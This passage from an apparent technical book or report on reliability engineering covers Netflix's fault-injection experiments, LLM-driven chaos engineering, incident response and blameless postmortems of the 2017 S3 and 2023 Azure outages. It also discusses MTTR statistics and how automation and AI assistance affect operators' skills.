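The calls to bookmarks come from a service named API, which has 180 servers in the example. ChAP starts two copies of API, one for each group, with two servers each. Netflix's gateway, which receives all requests from viewers' devices, adds a note to each request from the chosen users. The note travels with the request from service to service, as a trace identifier does, and determines which copy of API receives it. For users in the fault group, the note also causes the library that calls bookmarks to return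 an error. Each user stays in the same group throughout the experiment. Because each group has its own servers, engineers can see effects on processors and threads that would disappear in the average of 180 machines.

Netflix's ordinary metrics were about five minutes old, too old to protect users, so a separate program counts successful and failed video starts and reports to ChAP every second. If the fault group does much worse than the control group, ChAP ends the experiment. Experiments that run to the end go to Kayenta, the canary-analysis tool, for a proper statistical comparison. ChAP runs only on weekdays between 9 am and 5 pm, and never while Netflix is moving traffic out of a region. Tucker says any employee can stop all experiments with one button.

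As with a canary, keeping the groups small protects users but makes some faults harder to detect. Suppose each group starts 20,000 videos during an experiment, and the fault stops every video on a brand of television that 0.1% of users own. The fault group loses about 20 starts, which is too few to notice because two healthy groups would typically differ by about 200 (the square root of 40,000). Counting errors instead of starts helps detect faults that affect few users, but one device that keeps retrying can produce a burst of errors. Because of this noise, Basiri and colleagues had to raise the error threshold for stopping an experiment substantially.

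### Choosing experiments automatically

Netflix first let teams design their own experiments, but few did so regularly. It then built Monocle, which uses traces, metrics and settings to find which services each service calls, and generates experiments for those calls. The experiments make a call fail, or delay it to slightly less or slightly more than its timeout.

Monocle ranks the experiments by a score, which is the product of five numbers. The first is 100 for a call inside a wrapper that supplies a fallback, such as a list of popular films when the personalised list is unavailable, and 1 for a bare call. The second is 1,000 for a call that at least 10% of requests trigger, 100 for one that 1% to 10% trigger, and 0 for one below 0.1%. The third is one plus the number of retries, and the fourth is the number of wrappers or calls linked to this one. The fifth is 3 for a failure, 2 for a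 delay within the timeout and 1 for a longer delay. A wrapped call that half of all requests trigger, with one retry and one link, therefore scores 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 600,000 for a failure, or 60,000 if only 5% of requests trigger it.

Monocle gives an experiment a negative score if it looks unsafe, for example because the call has no fallback. It runs only experiments with positive scores, so it never tests calls triggered by fewer than one request in 1,000, which may include calls that matter only during start-up or recovery.

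In one experiment, Monocle added about 900 milliseconds to a call. By default, a wrapper has ten threads, each waiting for one reply at a time. If a reply normally takes 20 milliseconds, ten threads can handle 500 calls a second, but at 920 milliseconds they can handle only about 11. All the threads were occupied, so the wrapper rejected further calls and for a while gave everyone the fallback. The engineers fixed the problem by shortening the timeout, which had been much longer than the service normally needed.

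Basiri and colleagues report "several cases" of wrong timeouts and of services that turned out to matter more than their owners thought, but they give no totals for experiments or weaknesses. They found some problems without an experiment by comparing settings, such as wrappers that timed out after one second on calls that could take up to four seconds with retries.

An engineer had to check each weakness that the automatic experiments reported, which was slow and tedious. Tucker says Netflix had a lot of success finding problems with these experiments, but kept switching the system off because the analysis did not scale. A fault three layers down might appear only as an error on a viewer's television, and someone had to trace the connection.

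### Which combinations to try

Monocle makes one call fail at a time, but serious outages often happen only when several faults coincide. A system of 100 services has 4,950 pairs that could fail together and 161,700 triples. A team running five half-hour experiments at once for eight hours a day would need 62 working days to test every pair and about eight years to test every triple, and the services would change many times in those eight years.

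Lineage-driven fault injection reduces the number of fault combinations to test by starting with requests that succeeded. The lineage of a result is the record of everything that contributed to it. A combination of faults can make a request fail only if it blocks every way the system could answer that request.

Take a simplified request that an application server answers by reading a list of films from a cache. The first trace shows only the server and the cache, so the software tries making the cache fail. The request still succeeds, and the new trace shows that the server rebuilt the list using services X and Y. The software now knows two ways to answer, and a set of faults has to satisfy this condition to block both:

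(server or cache) and (server or X or Y)

The smallest sets that satisfy it are the server alone, the cache with X, and the cache with Y. Four services have 15 possible combinations of failures, but only these three are worth trying. Failing X and Y together, for instance, would be pointless because the cache would still answer.

Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues adapted the method for Netflix in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (2016). The research prototype, Molly, worked only on programs written in a special language and repeated each request exactly. Netflix could not meet either requirement, so the researchers used traces as the lineage and treated requests that used the same set of services as repeats of one another. A classifier predicted each new request's group from details such as its address and the type of device. The researchers judged success by what viewers'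 devices reported, and counted a weakness only if more than 75% of the affected requests failed. Because some faults also broke the devices' error reporting, they treated a missing report as a failure.

Researchers tested fault-injection software on the request that loads the Netflix application. That request touches dozens of services and hundreds of points where a fault could occur, so testing every combination would take about 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. The software covered the combinations it identified as relevant in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures that could stop people from watching, several of which required a combination of faults.

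That is roughly one critical failure for every 18 experiments, which is a very good rate. Nobody would have tried all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so a better comparison would be 200 experiments chosen at random or by Netflix's engineers, but the researchers did not report one for this request. They do cite earlier tests in which the prototype found bugs in standard protocols with far fewer runs than random injection needed. They also called the Netflix results preliminary. Asked later about the automatic experiments, Tucker said they used a different method.

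The method also overlooks anything missing from the traces, and it may still leave many experiments to run. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) points out that each chosen service can fail in different ways, such as stopping or responding late, which multiplies the number of experiments.

### Language models that run experiments

Commercial and open-source tools already inject faults and collect measurements automatically, but engineers still have to choose what to test, then fix the problems they find. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, a system that gives those jobs to language models. ChaosEater's agents read the configuration files of a Kubernetes system, choose measurements of normal behaviour, write test scripts for them, pick a failure scenario and plan the experiment.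 An existing tool injects the faults. If a script fails, an agent changes the configuration and repeats the experiment until every script passes.

The researchers planted one weakness in each of two systems and ran ChaosEater five times on each. The first system was a single web server configured never to restart after a crash. The second was a demonstration shop with 29 configuration files, in which only the front end ran as a single copy. ChaosEater repaired the web server every time, taking 11 minutes and costing $0.21 on average, and the shop four times out of five, taking 25 minutes and costing $0.84. Two engineers and three language models reviewed one run for each system and rated every phase positively.

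These are weak tests, because a simple rule that warns about single copies and disabled restarts would have found both weaknesses. The agents also set their thresholds so that the system passed before the experiment, so they would accept an existing fault as normal. The model was a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better. Kikuta and colleagues restrict the system to development environments for security reasons, and it can change only configuration files. The tests did not cover finding out which of many services caused a problem in production, which was the Netflix engineers' most time-consuming job.

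Other researchers choose faults differently. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a planner that steers experiments toward connections between components that earlier experiments did not cover. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults written by language models with faults produced by fixed rules in OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. It warns that a fault useful for testing may not resemble the faults that remain in production software, a concern for any model that invents faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) instead tests language-model agents, injecting faults while they work to measure how well they cope.

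### Harm to users

Any fault experiment can cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent. *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter by Netflix engineers in an O'Reilly book, notes that the Chernobyl disaster began with a test of a backup power source, and describes some Netflix experiments that affected more people than planned. Hochstein shows an error log from the fault-injection code itself, which was in a library that every application used.

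When the limits work, an experiment does as little harm as a failed canary. Stopping 1% of users from watching for five minutes does as much damage as three seconds of complete outage. But a fault can also reach users outside the experiment, for example if retries from the 1% overload a shared database.

Engineers disagree about whether to take this risk. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review, found that some authors prefer test environments, while others argue that these behave too differently from production. It concludes that production is generally better if engineers can control the faults. Alvaro and colleagues add that only real users can show whether the system worked for them. This is a good argument for Netflix, where the usual harm is a film that does not start. It is much weaker for a service that hospitals rely on. The operator of such a service should try faults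 on a test copy first and introduce into production only those that proved harmless in the copy.

### What a passed experiment shows

Experiments cover only the faults that the tools can inject. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the system coped. That experiment did not reproduce a later incident, in which none of the service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. But many different causes make a service either slow or unresponsive, so one experiment can show how the system would handle a bad release, a full disk or a broken network link. Tucker accepts that most Netflix outages come from combinations that nobody could easily have tested, and sees the experiments as a way to prevent the predictable ones.

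A passed experiment can also give engineers too much confidence. When one call fails, a retry may reach a healthy server, so the fallback is barely used. When the whole service fails, every request uses the fallback, which then carries 100 times the load it had in a 1% experiment. It may collapse, and retries may keep it from recovering. Netflix partly covers this gap with load tests, but they measure a service's capacity when its dependencies are healthy. In the talk *Chaos Engineering*, Jones (2018), another Netflix engineer, says only that the practice raises confidence in coping with failures, and that it does not by itself produce resilience.

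### Evidence that the practice reduces outages

Most of the evidence on chaos engineering comes from companies that use it or sell tools for it. *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule* (Cameron, 2018) credits Netflix's tools for limiting its downtime to a few minutes in the AWS outage of September 2015, when other companies were down for hours. Netflix may also have had better engineers, more spare capacity or less dependence on the services that failed, and one outage is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Hochstein quotes an academic reviewer who rejected a proposed workshop in 2016 on the grounds that accepting it would amount to endorsing the subject.

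Controlled evidence exists for narrower claims. Each ChAP experiment compares randomly chosen groups of users, so a large difference is good evidence that the injected fault harms users. Tests of the Molly prototype compared its search with a random one. Neither shows that a company running such experiments has fewer outages.

A large operator could test whether chaos experiments reduce incidents by running them on a randomly chosen half of its services. Suppose it has 200 services that each average one incident every two years, and the trial lasts a year. The half without experiments would have about 50 incidents. If the experiments halved the incident rate, the other half would have about 25, and the gap would be nearly three times the typical chance difference of 9. If they prevented only a fifth of incidents, the gap would be 10, which chance could easily produce, and the operator would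 need several years or many more services to detect the effect. The trial would probably understate the benefit, because fixes in one service also protect the services that call it, including those in the control group.

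## Incident response and blameless postmortems

Experiments and drills prevent only some outages, and the engineers who respond to the rest usually understand only part of the system. Large operators therefore decide in advance who will take charge, what to try first and how to review the event afterwards. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) divides an incident into detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation (ending the harm to users). In practice, engineers often mitigate an incident before diagnosing it.

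### From the first alarm to recovery

Responders first hear of an incident from a monitor's alarm or a customer's complaint. Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues warn in *Detection Is Better Than Cure* that poor monitoring delays both detection and mitigation. Monitoring seems to be weaker for newer services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) covers four years of incidents at Microsoft. According to RDEL's newsletter summary, *What makes production incidents in GenAI services different from traditional cloud incidents?*, people reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the traditional ones. Monitor alarms were false 11.0% of the time for generative AI services and 3.8% of the time for traditional services.

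The engineer on call then has to judge how serious the problem is. According to Klein's *The Time It Wasn't DNS*, an "incident" at Azure is only an alarm in a queue. Engineers declare an outage when they have confirmed harm to customers or think it is imminent. They reserve severity 1 for outages that cross a boundary Azure had promised would hold, such as one that takes down a whole availability zone or several regions. Severity 0 gets the same technical response, plus extra work to inform customers and executives. Severity can be hard to judge. *Dear researchers* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that employees often see new features before customers do, so a fault they report may affect nobody else. Some operators check Downdetector, a public site where users report problems, to find out whether their own service is down.

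In a serious outage, one person becomes the incident commander, a role borrowed from the fire services. The commander makes the decisions and normally leaves the technical work to others, while someone else keeps customers and managers informed. O'Reilly's *Incident Response*, a chapter of Google's workbook, recommends a clear line of command, defined roles and a running record of what responders try. These practices matter most when several teams are involved, because if two teams change the system at the same time, nobody can tell which change helped, and one may undo the other. Hochstein adds that engineers who join late face many chat messages and shared documents, and can't tell which information is current.

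### Restoring a system before understanding it

Hochstein distinguishes responding to an incident from debugging. An engineer who is debugging wants to find the fault and fix it permanently, while a responder wants the system working again as soon as possible. Responders therefore undo a recent change just because the trouble began at about the same time, which would be weak evidence in debugging. They can do this because each common remedy depends on a much simpler fact than the cause of the failure:

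| Action | What engineers need to be right about | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back a release or turn off a flag | The system worked before the change | The overload now sustains itself, or the change altered stored data |
| Restart a program | It works when freshly started | It reads the same bad data again |
| Drain traffic to another region | That region is healthy and has room | The fault is in every region |
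| Shed load | The system works with fewer requests | The fault does not depend on load |

Suppose engineers think there is a 30% chance that a recent release caused an outage. A rollback takes 5 minutes, and a diagnosis would take 40, followed by a 5-minute repair. If they roll back first, the outage lasts 5 minutes when the release is responsible and 50 minutes when it isn't. That averages 36.5 minutes, compared with 45 if they diagnose first. Rolling back first is quicker on average whenever the release has more than a one-in-nine chance of being responsible. If colleagues continue the diagnosis during the rollback, a rollback is worth trying at even lower odds.

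Some remedies are much stranger. In April 2026 a new service inside Bluesky, a social network, sent messages listing 15,000 to 20,000 items each, and the receiving program opened a separate network connection for every item at once. The program ran out of ports, the numbers that tell connections apart. It then wrote so many errors to disk that it ran out of memory, and the operating system killed it. Before finding the cause, engineers gave the program far more ports by making each connection start from a random choice of about 16 million local addresses instead of always using the same one. Jim Calabro, a Bluesky engineer whom Hochstein quotes, said the fix was "insane but did the job", and the company removed it after repairing the real fault. During the outage, Calabro had wrongly blamed an outside provider on Bluesky's status page because he had seen data going missing on the way from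 that provider.

Two studies at Microsoft found that engineers often end an outage without repairing the fault. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu et al., 2019) examined all 112 high-severity incidents that software bugs caused at Azure between March and September 2018. Engineers ended 56% of them without patching the code, most often by restarting programs, moving work elsewhere or adding machines. Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues studied 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams from May 2021 to May 2022. According to *How to fight production incidents?* (2023), Andrey Satarin's talk on their paper, bugs in code or configuration caused about 40% of the incidents, but engineers mitigated about 80% without a code or configuration fix. Rollback was the most common method.

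These remedies leave the fault in place, and a restart also erases the memory that might have shown what went wrong. In the review afterwards, engineers work out the cause and decide what to repair.

### The blameless postmortem

Google's *Postmortem Culture* defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the actions people took, the root causes and the follow-up work. Google's teams decide in advance which events require one, typically any data loss, downtime beyond a set threshold, or a failure that monitoring missed. Senior engineers check that the draft is complete and covers the causes in enough depth, and the team then shares it as widely as possible. New reliability engineers sometimes re-enact the incident from an old postmortem.

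John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued for blameless postmortems in a 2012 essay, which he later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. He wanted engineers whose actions contributed to a failure to describe what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. If a company punishes engineers for mistakes, they stop reporting details, managers learn less about how the work is really done, and hidden weaknesses remain until they cause another failure.

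The reviewer's main question is why an action made sense to the person at the time. Allspaw reasons that it must have, or the person would not have taken it. An explanation such as "the engineer should have been more careful", which Allspaw calls the first story, does not answer this question or identify anything to repair. The second story describes the tools, information and pressures that made the action seem reasonable. Hindsight makes the second story hard to find, because a reviewer who knows the result can easily see warnings that meant little beforehand. Allspaw later acknowledged that his essay contained no practical guidance, and Etsy (2016) published a guide for people who lead these reviews.

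### The S3 outage of February 2017

On 28 February 2017, AWS engineers were investigating why the billing system for S3 was running slowly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, one of them followed an established playbook and entered a command at 9:37 AM Pacific time to remove a few servers. One of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed many more. Some of these servers supported the index, which records where every object in the region is stored, and others supported the placement system, which allocates space for new objects. Both systems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, during which S3 could not answer requests. Customers could begin to read their data again at 12:26 PM and to store new data by 1:54 PM.

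King (2017), in *Here’s Why Amazon’s Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*, told Fortune's readers that a typo was all it took to bring down the internet. AWS's own account has several more factors, each with a repair:

| Contributing factor | AWS's response |
|---|---|
| The tool removed too many servers too quickly | Made it remove servers more slowly |
| The tool could leave a system with too few servers to run | Made it refuse to go below a minimum |
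| Other tools might have the same weakness | Began checking them |
| Nobody had fully restarted these systems in the larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown greatly | Brought forward a plan to divide the index into smaller parts that restart faster |
| The console for updating AWS's status page depended on S3 | Moved the console to several regions |

The engineer's action is understandable because the command came from an approved playbook and S3's designers had built the system to lose servers with little effect on customers. Firing the engineer would not have prevented the next mistake. If engineers enter 5,000 such commands a year and mistype one in 1,000, they will make about five mistakes a year whoever they are. With the new limits, the same mistyped command would remove a few servers slowly and then stop.

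AWS's account is incomplete as a second story because it omits what the engineer typed, what the tool displayed, and whether the tool asked for confirmation. Outside readers can learn how AWS limited the damage, but not why the mistake was easy to make.

### What studies of incident reports found

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, used 1,247 news stories and company reports about 597 outages at 32 internet services from 2009 to 2015 to study why services fail even when operators keep spare copies of everything. They concluded that a spare helps only if software detects the failure, switches over correctly and finds a spare that works. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, all three succeed only 86% of the time. The outages included failures at every step, such as a bug that crashed both the main system and its backups because they ran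 the same code.

No cause was public for 355 of the outages. Among the 242 with a known cause, upgrades were the most common, followed by network failures and bugs. Gunawi and colleagues could give one outage several cause labels, and human error made up only 4% of the labels. It applied to 14 outages, about 6% of those with a known cause. *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow* (Gupta, 2025) instead gives human error as the leading cause of datacentre outages, at "85% by some estimates". The two figures cover different kinds of outage, but much of the gap probably comes from labelling. Gunawi and colleagues used the human-error label only if a report clearly supported it. Someone classifying the S3 outage, for example, could call it a human error, a badly designed tool or a slow restart.

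Liu and colleagues could be more precise about bugs because they had access to Microsoft's internal records. Error-handling code caused 31% of the incidents they studied, which fits what AWS engineers have reported. Another 21% happened because one component changed its data format and another still expected the old one. For example, one service began returning a "not found" error instead of an empty list when it found no results, which broke the programs that called it. All but one of these format bugs involved more than one process or machine, so a team that understood only its own component could easily miss them. Configuration errors were rare, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Microsoft's testing tools. An operator without those tools would probably see more.

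In the generative AI study, infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of incidents, configuration errors 24.5% and code bugs 21.5%, according to RDEL. Invalid or poor-quality output was the symptom in 14.5% of incidents. Engineers took longer to mitigate generative AI incidents than traditional ones.

Studies of postmortems are also limited by what the postmortems omit. Ghosh and colleagues excluded incidents without a complete postmortem. According to Satarin's talk, even in the complete ones, engineers often could not explain why mitigation had been slow.

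### One root cause or many contributing factors

Many companies still look for one root cause, often by asking "why?" five times. Klein, who runs Azure's reviews of its largest outages, argues against this, citing the outage of 25 January 2023, when Microsoft's global network was down for about an hour and 40 minutes after an engineer entered a command on a router.

The problem began about two months earlier, when Microsoft was adding routers of a new type and had to change their addresses. Its engineers wrote a procedure for the change. Because the routers carried no customer traffic yet, the procedure did not go through the peer review or the test on a virtual copy of the network that production changes require. When one router had trouble after its change, the manufacturer suggested a command, and senior engineers added it to the procedure.

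In January, a Microsoft engineer entered a router command that he knew as safe. Microsoft uses routers from three manufacturers. On two of their operating systems the command affects only one router, but on the third it made the entire network recalculate its routes. The engineer also expected the access-control system to block anything dangerous, but Microsoft had not finished checking which commands to block on the new routers. The procedure lacked the usual wait of about an hour after a production change, so 33 minutes later, unaware of the damage, he entered the command on a second router. The network had almost recovered, and the second command made the outage worse.

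Klein counts something as a contributing factor if customers would not have had the same outage without it. By that test, the missing review, the manufacturer's advice and the unfinished check are all causes, and there is no logical reason to single one out. Asking five whys would follow one chain of causes and miss the others. Factors close to the outage suggest quick repairs, and within days Microsoft had made its external routing less sensitive to internal recalculation. Factors further back, such as the habit of skipping reviews for "non-production" work, may contribute to many other outages.

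Naming a single cause is still useful for some purposes. Ghosh and colleagues gave each incident exactly one cause so that they could count incidents by cause, and engineers need to know which line of code to change. Klein decides where to stop listing factors by looking for those that connect to many others or have appeared in earlier incidents, which seems reasonable.

### Accountability and unfinished repairs

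After the 2023 outage, customers asked whether Microsoft had fired the engineer, and it had not. They reasonably wanted someone to answer for the failure. Allspaw argues that engineers who feel safe take responsibility more readily, because they know their own mistake best and can help prevent the next one. He accepts that some behaviour is unacceptable, but wants the people who do the work to help decide what counts. The Friday Deploy's *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* adds that a review must still discuss mistakes openly.

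Blamelessness also makes it easier for a postmortem to leave out managers' decisions. Before its 2017 S3 outage, AWS had planned to divide the S3 index into smaller parts later that year, which would have shortened the outage if done sooner. AWS mentions the plan but does not explain the timing. A review can examine such a choice without accusing anyone by asking what the managers knew and what other work they prioritized.

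Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages, but offers no comparison with teams that do not write them. The benefit depends on whether engineers finish the repairs. In a later workbook chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, Google warns that teams often forget repairs they do not formally track. It wants each repair to have one owner, a priority, a tracking number and a result that someone can check. A repair such as "Make humans less error-prone" has no result to check. Google also holds two "FixIt" weeks a year, with small prizes for the engineers who close the most postmortem items.

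Completing the repairs after one outage can limit the harm from a later one, as happened at Google. Automation for retiring a rack of cache servers failed partway, and engineers ran it again. By then the list of machines to retire was empty, and the software treated an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every such server in the world. Google's main datacentres took over the traffic, so users noticed only slight delays, but engineers needed two days to reinstall the machines. They then spent several weeks adding checks. Three years later a similar fault took some of the cache sites out of use, and Google reports that the earlier repairs greatly reduced the harm. Cloudflare, by contrast, had its second outage of 2025 before it had finished the repairs it promised after the first.

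### What public reports are for

A public report also helps a company keep its customers, which gives it a reason to leave out embarrassing details. AWS promises that its public summaries will describe the scope of an outage, the contributing factors and the actions it has taken. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer compared how three cloud providers handled regional outages. It criticised AWS as opaque and credited Azure with greater transparency. After many outages, Azure's engineering leaders answer questions in a live session that anyone can join.

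Nobody checks these incident reports the way governments check transport. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that public bodies assess the safety of cars, while cloud services have no standard evaluation of reliability. Customers can compare the times in a report with their own records, but they have to trust the company about the causes and the repairs.

Researchers have also come to depend on these reports. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) contains 950 of them from five systems, with 911 root causes and 832 mitigations. Gunawi and colleagues found a fix in only 24% of their cases, but the difference does not prove that companies have become more open, because many of the earlier study's sources were news stories. Atlassian and GitHub account for 60% of the newer collection, which does not include AWS.

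### Mean time to recovery

Many companies judge their incident response by mean time to recovery (MTTR), the average length of their incidents. Medrano Llama (2022) lists calculating such averages among the uses of postmortems. The length of even a single incident depends on which event counts as its end. The S3 outage lasted 2 hours and 49 minutes if it ended when customers could first read data again, or 4 hours and 17 minutes if it ended when they could store data again. ITPro gives two hours, but its end time, 11:37 AM, is when AWS regained the ability to update its status page.

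A few very long incidents can also dominate the average. Suppose a team has ten incidents in a quarter, nine lasting 30 minutes and one lasting 20 hours. The mean is 147 minutes, which is far from the length of any of them. If the nine short incidents last 15 minutes each in the next quarter but the long one lasts 24 hours, the mean rises to 158 minutes, although the team resolved nine of the ten incidents twice as fast. If the team had instead automated the nine easy repairs, only the 20-hour incident would remain, and the mean would be about eight times as high as in the first quarter.

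Real improvements in incident length are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose the standard deviation of incident lengths is twice their mean, which is plausible when most incidents are short and a few last for days. The averages of two periods with 50 incidents each would then typically differ by about 40% by chance (2 × √(2/50)). A company would need about 3,200 incidents in each period for a 10% improvement to be twice the typical chance difference. Davidovič, a Google engineer, simulated improvements on real incident data in 2021 and concluded that changes in MTTR were not a reliable sign of them. The VOID, a public database of incident reports, has also advised against using MTTR because incident lengths are so uneven.

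The error budget is a better measure of harm because it counts every failed request and does not require anyone to decide when an incident began or ended. It does not measure how well engineers responded. Hochstein objects to any record that keeps only an incident's cause and duration, because it omits the details engineers could learn from. He wants researchers to publish case studies of how people diagnosed and mitigated outages.

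## How automation affects operators' skill

When a team automates its easy repairs, its engineers handle only the hard incidents and may see too few to stay good at them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

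To take over from automation, an operator needs knowledge of the process. People learn this by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute, and they remember it only if they use it often. A once-experienced operator who has only watched an automated plant for years is inexperienced again, but has to step in when something unusual is happening and the work needs more skill than average. The operator also lacks current information about the process. Operators who ran plants by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and an emergency leaves no time for that.

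People cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens, so an alarm has to monitor it, and someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Operators are also supposed to check the computer's decisions, even though the company automated those decisions because the computer makes them better.

The harm to operators' skill may take years to appear, because the first people to supervise an automated plant still have the skill they gained by running it by hand. Their successors never get that practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

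Suppose eight engineers share 400 incidents a year, or 50 each. If software handles 95% of them, 20 remain, or 2.5 for each engineer. A new engineer would need 20 years to see as many incidents as a colleague used to see in one, and nearly all of them would be difficult.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research on airline pilots in which automation left manual skills largely intact, contrary to Bainbridge's expectation that physical skills would decay. The pilots instead got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Engineers who run software rely mostly on these abilities, so the finding makes Bainbridge's argument more relevant to them.

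### Automation surprise

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots who could not tell what their cockpit automation was doing or why, a problem they called automation surprise. It is most likely when software can act without a person's approval and gives little sign of what it is doing.

In cloud infrastructure, software often restarts programs, replaces servers and moves traffic before anyone looks at the problem. An engineer who stops a faulty program may find that the scheduler has started it again. Reed, in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a recorded talk by an incident manager, points out that during an incident a script seems to be acting on its own, and engineers just want it to stop. In the review afterwards, they can read the code and see that the script followed the instructions someone wrote.

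Automation can also hide a fault until it is too large to control, which Bainbridge called camouflage. Suppose a service needs 100 servers and software adds more whenever the service slows down, up to a limit of 200. Each release increases the computing work per request by 10%. After seven releases the service needs 195 servers and users have noticed nothing. The eighth raises the need to 214, and the service becomes overloaded. The engineer on duty will probably blame the eighth release, although each of the other seven increased the work by the same percentage.

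Written procedures help only with failures that someone foresaw. In October 2025, AWS had no procedure for restoring its lease manager. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

### How often people still have to step in

Courtney Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, looked for these problems in the VOID database, which she runs. A search of more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "retry storm" found 459, and the final analysis covered 189 of them. For each incident, the researchers recorded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped with the solution. They also noted whether people had to intervene and whether automation came up in the follow-up work. Automation often had several of these roles,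 and it sometimes made matters worse unexpectedly.

People had to intervene in about 142 of the 189 incidents (75%). This overstates how often automation needs help, because public reports leave out most of the faults that software repairs by itself. The figure is better evidence that when automation is involved in an incident serious enough to write about, people usually have to finish the repair. Nash did not measure whether those people had become less skilled.

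### Measured effects of AI help on learning

The clearest measurement is from a randomised experiment at Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The participants were 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. All 52 then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

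Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The effect size was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010), so a random person from the AI group would score below a random person from the other group about 70% of the time. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain.

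The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill that matters most in an outage. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

Scores in the AI group varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort 24 people in the group by behaviour. Twelve relied on the assistant to write or debug their code, and averaged about 33%. The other twelve asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who had no AI. More able or curious programmers may ask more questions, so we can't conclude from this that asking questions protects learning.

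The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured how well people learned something new, not whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect the harm to be greater with coding agents, which need less thought from the user than a chat assistant does.

Evidence of lost skill comes mainly from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2025 study of experienced doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals may explain the drop, and an earlier randomised trial had found that this kind of AI gave no benefit.

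### Evidence on operations staff

No published study appears to have tested whether engineers who run production systems lose skill as automation takes over their incidents. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) comes close. In that study, an on-call team of eight engineers at AWS used an AI agent on 232 incidents over 17 weeks. The agent read the team's runbooks and commented on each new ticket, typically within 36 seconds. In the second half of the study, it also suggested improvements to the runbooks after each incident.

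D'Antonio and Xie measured how long tickets stayed open and how the runbooks changed, but not what the engineers could do without the agent. The runbooks grew from about 61,000 words to 76,000 in the first eight weeks. Tickets created by alarms stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second, so even the gain in speed is uncertain.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a system for network operations in which each type of incident moves from supervised to fully automatic repair as its playbook proves reliable. Engineers then concentrate on new kinds of failure. The paper presents this as a benefit and adds that playbooks preserve knowledge that only senior engineers used to have. Bainbridge would expect engineers to struggle with these new failures, because no playbook covers them and engineers who no longer handle routine incidents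 have less experience to draw on.

The remaining evidence is opinion and anecdote. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw workers losing skills. Reed describes responders who used AI to copy a feature into a service written in Go, a programming language they barely knew. They could not review the result properly, and it caused another incident. He estimates that this made the first incident last two to three times as long, but says he cannot prove it.

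### Keeping operators in practice

Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift or, where that would be absurd, giving them a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. Software teams run similar exercises called game days, in which one engineer secretly injects a fault for the others to find. Reed recommends using them to practise stabilising a system quickly, which gives the team longer to understand it.

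One two-hour exercise a month would give each of the eight engineers 12 practice incidents a year, nearly five times as many as the real incidents that automation leaves them. It would also take at least half the time most engineers spend on learning. According to APMdigest, a 2026 survey of reliability engineers found that most spent three to four hours a month on new skills, and that 6% had protected time for it.

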